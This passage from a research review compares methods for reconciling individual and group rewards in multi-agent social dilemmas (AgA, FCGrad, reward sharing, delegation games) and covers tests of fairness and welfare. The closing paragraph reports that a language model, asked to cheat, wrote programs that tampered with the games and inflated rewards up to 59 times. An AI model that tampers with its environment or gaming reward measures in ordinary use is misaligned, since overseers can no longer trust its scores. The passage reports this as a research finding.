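1. Estimate its own expected reward and the group's average, and compute the gradient of each.
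2. Take the inner product of the two gradients. If it is zero or positive, they do not conflict, and the agent follows a weighted sum of them.
3. If it is negative and the agent expects no more than the group average, follow the individual gradient after removing the part that opposes the collective one.
4. If it is negative and the agent expects more than the average, follow the collective gradient after removing the part that opposes the individual one.

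Suppose an agent's individual gradient is (−1, 1) and the collective gradient is (1, 0). Their inner product is −1, so they conflict. If the agent is worse off than average, FCGrad removes the first component of the individual gradient and updates the agent along (0, 1). A small step in this direction raises the agent's own reward and leaves the group's average almost unchanged.

Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough conflict step of this kind does not lower either quantity. The proof covers only one agent's update, so the other agents' rewards may fall when that agent updates. They also prove that each agent's reward converges to the group average if conflicts keep recurring, a condition they acknowledge may fail in practice.

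Kim and Sycara tested FCGrad, AgA and five other methods in three games, with four seeds each, and altered the games to make fairness harder. In Coins, two agents earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin is its color. Kim and Sycara made 15 out of 16 coins green, which favors the green agent. In Cleanup and Harvest, they used four agents with fixed, unequal starting positions. Two agents in Cleanup started near the waste and two near the orchard, while in Harvest two started near the apples and two farther away.

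The Gini coefficients, where lower means more equal, were:

| Method | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective reward only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Individual reward only | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Weighted sum of the two gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| PCGrad (an earlier projection method) | 0.039 | 0.469 | 0.101 |
| AgA | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
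| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In all three games, AgA was fairer than training on the collective reward alone, which supports Li and colleagues' claim that it gives individuals more weight. In Coins, the coefficients mean that the better-off agent received about 97% of the total reward under collective training, 74% under AgA and 51% under FCGrad.

But in Cleanup, the AgA agents struggled to learn, and equality is worth little if everyone earns almost nothing. Inequity aversion is another example of this. It had the lowest Gini coefficient in Harvest, but Kim and Sycara describe its performance there as poor. AgA did better in Harvest than inequity aversion and individual training, but worse than FCGrad.

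The weighted sum is an especially useful comparison because it combines the individual and collective gradients without AgA's curvature term or sign rule. It was fairer than AgA in Coins and Cleanup but less fair in Harvest, so in this test, at least, those two additions did not consistently improve fairness.

Kim and Sycara's Gini coefficient of 0.331 in Cleanup corresponds to an E of 0.669, far below the 0.959 that Li and colleagues reported. But Kim and Sycara used a different setup, in which agents had unequal starting positions, the collective reward was a plain average and each agent trained its own policy. The last two changes removed the fairness term and the shared policy, both of which may have helped AgA in the original experiments.

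There are also reasons to be cautious about AgA's poor result in Cleanup. Kim and Sycara were comparing AgA with their own method, FCGrad, in games they had modified to bring out the problem FCGrad addresses. They set FCGrad's weighting separately for each game, at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, but they don't report the λ they used for AgA in the main text or the appendix. Li and colleagues found that results depend on λ, so a poor choice could explain some of the failure. Kim and Sycara also capped the length of gradients at 0.5, while Li and colleagues had capped it at 40 in Cleanup and Harvest. The cap may matter more for AgA because its updates grow with λ.

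## What the work contributes to value alignment among many agents

In multi-agent learning, "align" often means making the agents' incentives agree with a stated goal for the group, while in AI safety it usually means making AI systems pursue what people value. Li and colleagues designed AgA to reconcile individual incentives with a group goal, and they did not test whether it makes agents pursue human values.

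Du and colleagues' agents learn nothing from people. The game's rules set the reward for an apple at 1, and the designer chooses the collective loss before training starts. If the polluted river in Cleanup also harmed a village downstream, AgA would still train the agents to clean only as much as the apple harvest required.

### How Du connects cooperation and human values

Du has worked on both kinds of alignment. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Values*, slides for a talk on 1 June 2023, Du (2023) noted that successes in games such as Go and StarCraft II often relied on well-specified reward functions. She warned that agents may exploit flaws in a reward function and asked whether they could learn without a well-specified one. AgA needs such a function for every agent. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning in a Complex World*, a conference abstract from the same year, Du (2023) listed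 cooperation between agents and learning with human involvement as separate research areas.

Her later talk abstracts connect these areas more closely. On 29 February 2024, the same month the AgA paper first appeared, she spoke about an "agent alignment problem". According to the talk's abstract, *Learning to Cooperate in Multi-Agent Systems* (MBZUAI, 2024), agents should follow their users' intentions and adapt to changing circumstances, and alignment requires considering the "norms, expectations, and values of the affected groups". For a seminar on 28 March 2025, UCL ELLIS (2025) listed "cooperative alignments" among the contributions she would discuss.

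In November 2026, the website of Du's Cooperative AI Lab listed its areas of work as multi-agent cooperation, human-AI coordination and "scalable alignment", which includes human value learning. The list doesn't mention AgA, which fits most naturally under multi-agent cooperation. A designer could combine AgA with value learning by first estimating each agent's reward from human preferences, but any errors in those estimates would carry over into both the individual and the collective gradient.

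### The selfishness level

Du has also studied the conflict between individual and group interests by changing rewards. Krzysztof Apt and Guido Schäfer introduced one way to measure this conflict, the selfishness level, in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011). If each player receives its own payoff plus α times social welfare, the selfishness level is the smallest α at which the group's best outcome becomes a Nash equilibrium. In the two-player public goods game, contributing one more unit lowers the contributor's own payoff by 0.25 and raises welfare by 0.5, so the selfishness level is 0.5.

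For two-player dilemmas with two choices, Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, give the formula

(T − R) / (2R − T),

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and T is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator. It applies when T is larger than R and an exploited cooperator earns 0. If T is no larger than R, the level is zero. A Stag Hunt therefore has a selfishness level of zero, although cautious players may still fail to hunt together.

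Roesch and colleagues extended the measure to two-player sequential dilemmas by taking the highest level found in any critical state. Calculating the measure for Cleanup and Harvest was too complex, so they set α by hand. Setting it to 100 noticeably improved welfare in both games. At that value, an agent's own apple counts for 101 and anyone else's for 100, so the agents have almost the same goal. SL, the baseline that came second to AgA in Cleanup and StarCraft, is based on this approach.

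Du and colleagues also argue that a simulated game's payoffs can be a misspecified objective, which needs outside intervention to match human values. This would connect aligning individual and collective objectives to aligning agents with human values if total reward were a good measure of what people value, but their experiments did not test whether it is.

### The self-interest level

Richard Willis, Du, Joel Leibo and Michael Luck asked how much of their own reward agents can keep while still cooperating. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), they introduced the self-interest level to measure this in one-shot games. Each agent keeps a proportion s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate whatever the others do.

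With two players, this is the reward sharing that Peysakhovich and Lerer used. In the public goods game, agents do better by contributing once they share more than a quarter of their rewards, so they can keep up to three quarters. Keeping three quarters gives the same balance between an agent's own reward and its partner's as a selfishness level of 0.5. The self-interest level is a stricter test, however, because it requires cooperation to be the best choice even when others defect.

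The two measures can also respond differently to group size. If cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises every other agent's by 2, the selfishness level falls from 1 with two agents to 1/17 with ten, because the welfare total includes more agents. The share that agents can keep stays at two thirds.

For longer games, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated s* by experiment:

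1. Train agents on their own rewards, starting with one agent and adding others until the group is complete.
2. Lower s in steps and continue training at each value.
3. Choose the largest s whose average total reward is not significantly worse than the best result.

Starting with selfish agents makes the test harder, so if they switch to cooperation, the result is less likely to depend on a lucky starting point.

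Willis and colleagues tested groups of seven agents in versions of Harvest and Cleanup, with five training runs each. In Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents kept the apples growing, but larger groups stripped the patches. The full group earned an average total of 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, so Willis and colleagues placed s* between 0.29 and 0.33. In Cleanup, they placed it between 0.25 and 0.29. At s = 0.25, each agent keeps a quarter of its own reward, compared with a seventh under equal sharing, and values its own reward twice as much as any one partner's.

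In one Cleanup run, an agent learned to clean full-time. It collected no apples but received a share of everyone else's. AgA could also train an agent to clean, but that agent would earn nothing for its work because AgA leaves rewards unchanged.

Reward exchange did not help in a third game, Externality Mushrooms. Selfish agents trained from scratch mostly ate mushrooms that rewarded only the eater. They would have earned more in the long run by eating a kind that rewarded everyone, because each kind grows back when agents eat it. The agents failed to learn about this delayed benefit, so limited ability held them back more than conflicting interests did.

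### SocialJax and the best balance between self and group

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, built a suite of nine social-dilemma environments that run on graphics processors. Du is the last of the paper's six authors. Training is at least 50 times faster than in Melting Pot, an earlier suite, used with a standard training library. A billion steps of the game Coins take less than 3 hours instead of about 150.

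Guo and colleagues also tested reward exchange. The table shows average returns for different weights on each partner's reward, where 0 means an agent considers only its own reward and 1 means it values everyone's equally. In Gift Refinement, agents can give tokens to others, which makes the tokens more valuable.

| Environment | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
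| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

The Clean Up result supports an idea behind AgA, that training agents on their individual interests as well as the group's may lead to better results for the group. The best weight, 0.5, matches the balance that Willis and colleagues found in their version of the game. But in Harvest: Open and Gift Refinement, agents did best when they valued everyone's reward equally, so including individual interests can also reduce welfare.

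SocialJax does not include AgA. Adding it would greatly reduce the computing time needed to repeat the Cleanup and Harvest experiments, for which Li and colleagues used only three seeds.

### Delegation games

People may soon have AI agents that negotiate, drive or schedule meetings on their behalf. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, model this situation with a group of people, called principals, who each delegate to one agent. They distinguish four properties:

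- **Individual alignment** is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's.
- **Individual capability** is how well an agent pursues its own preferences, given what the others do.
- **Collective alignment** is how similar the agents' preferences are to each other.
- **Collective capability** is how well the agents avoid losing welfare to their selfish incentives.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of these can vary while the other three stay the same. They also show that in some games every agent shares its principal's preferences and acts on them perfectly, yet the only equilibrium gives welfare close to the lowest possible. Aligning each agent with its own user is therefore not enough to ensure good outcomes for the group, which is a good reason to study cooperation as part of value alignment.

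In these terms, AgA mainly increases collective capability, since it does not make the agents' preferences more alike. Reward sharing does increase collective alignment, but it can reduce individual alignment, since an agent that values other people's rewards no longer has exactly its principal's preferences. This problem disappears if the principals really pay each other, because their interests then change too.

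Perfectly aligned and cooperative agents can still produce a poor result if they give some people too much weight. Sourbut (2024), in *Cooperation and Alignment in Delegation Games*, calls the missing condition calibration. Suppose a change raises one agent's reward by 1 and lowers another's by 2, reducing the total by 1. The collective gradient points away from this change. If the first agent's owner multiplies all its rewards by ten, the agent's preferences stay the same, but the change now appears to raise the total by 8. AgA doesn't protect against this when its collective loss is a simple sum.

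### Agents with different owners

AgA needs every agent's loss, so it would be hard to use when the agents have different owners. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* gives each agent its own update but has the same problem. Competing companies would have to share information about rewards and training that they might prefer to keep private.

Companies that train their agents with AgA would need a reason to keep using it. Suppose two companies use AgA in the public goods game until both agents contribute everything and earn 1.5 each. If one company goes back to training its agent on the agent's individual gradient, that agent stops contributing and earns 1.75, while the other agent's payoff falls to 0.75. If both companies do this, each agent earns 1. The choice of training rule is therefore a social dilemma with the same payoffs as the original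 game.

In larger groups, one selfish agent may be enough to cause serious harm. Guo and colleagues found that a single defector in Harvest: Open greatly reduced the others' returns, typically by taking the last apple in a patch.

Recent work with language models has a similar limitation. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write a program to control all ten agents in a social dilemma and improve it over three rounds. In Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved a total reward of 1.79 per step when its feedback contained only the average reward, and 2.75 when the feedback also included measures such as equality and sustainability. Gallego attributes the gain to these measures helping the model tell whether a low reward means too few cleaners or too many.

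In a later study, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 redesign how another model writes the program. When the aim was to help the worst-off agent in Cleanup, the resulting programs usually made agents take turns cleaning. When Gemini wrote the programs, equality was 0.98 under this aim, compared with 0.55 when the aim was total reward, and total reward was only 1% lower.

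But the agents do not choose their programs separately, so Gallego describes their cooperation as "a joint-optimization outcome, not an equilibrium under individual rationality". This also applies to AgA, particularly in Cleanup and Harvest, where one policy controlled all the agents. Good results there do not show that the agents would keep cooperating if their owners could retrain them separately.

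Reward exchange is better suited to agents with separate owners. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could share part of their profits, which would give each nation a reason to protect the others' catch. Each owner could then train its agent to maximize that owner's income after the exchange. The owners would still need a binding contract, but payments are probably easier to check than another company's training code.

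### Systems with one designer

Many systems have a single designer. A city can train the controllers for all its traffic lights together, and an energy company can do the same for its batteries. In these systems, no controller has an owner who could gain by switching it to a selfish training rule. Du's group, the Cooperative AI Lab, also works on such problems, and in September 2024 it announced that *Nature Machine Intelligence* had featured its research on large-scale networked control.

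A single designer could train every agent on the group's reward, but Du and colleagues point out that individual rewards are easier to learn from. Individual rewards can also represent people whom the group's total might neglect, such as drivers waiting at a quiet junction. Training agents on both kinds of reward for a single designer is probably the most promising use for AgA, provided that the designer controls all the agents that matter. A city that owns the traffic lights may not control the navigation apps that respond to them. Du and colleagues did not test AgA agents with unfamiliar partners.

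The designer must still decide what counts as good traffic. Residents may care about noise and safety as well as waiting times, but AgA will account for noise and safety only if someone includes them in the losses. Good scores can also be misleading. When Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to cheat at the social-dilemma games, it wrote five programs that tampered with them. Such attacks raised rewards by as much as 59 times and also improved the measured social outcomes.
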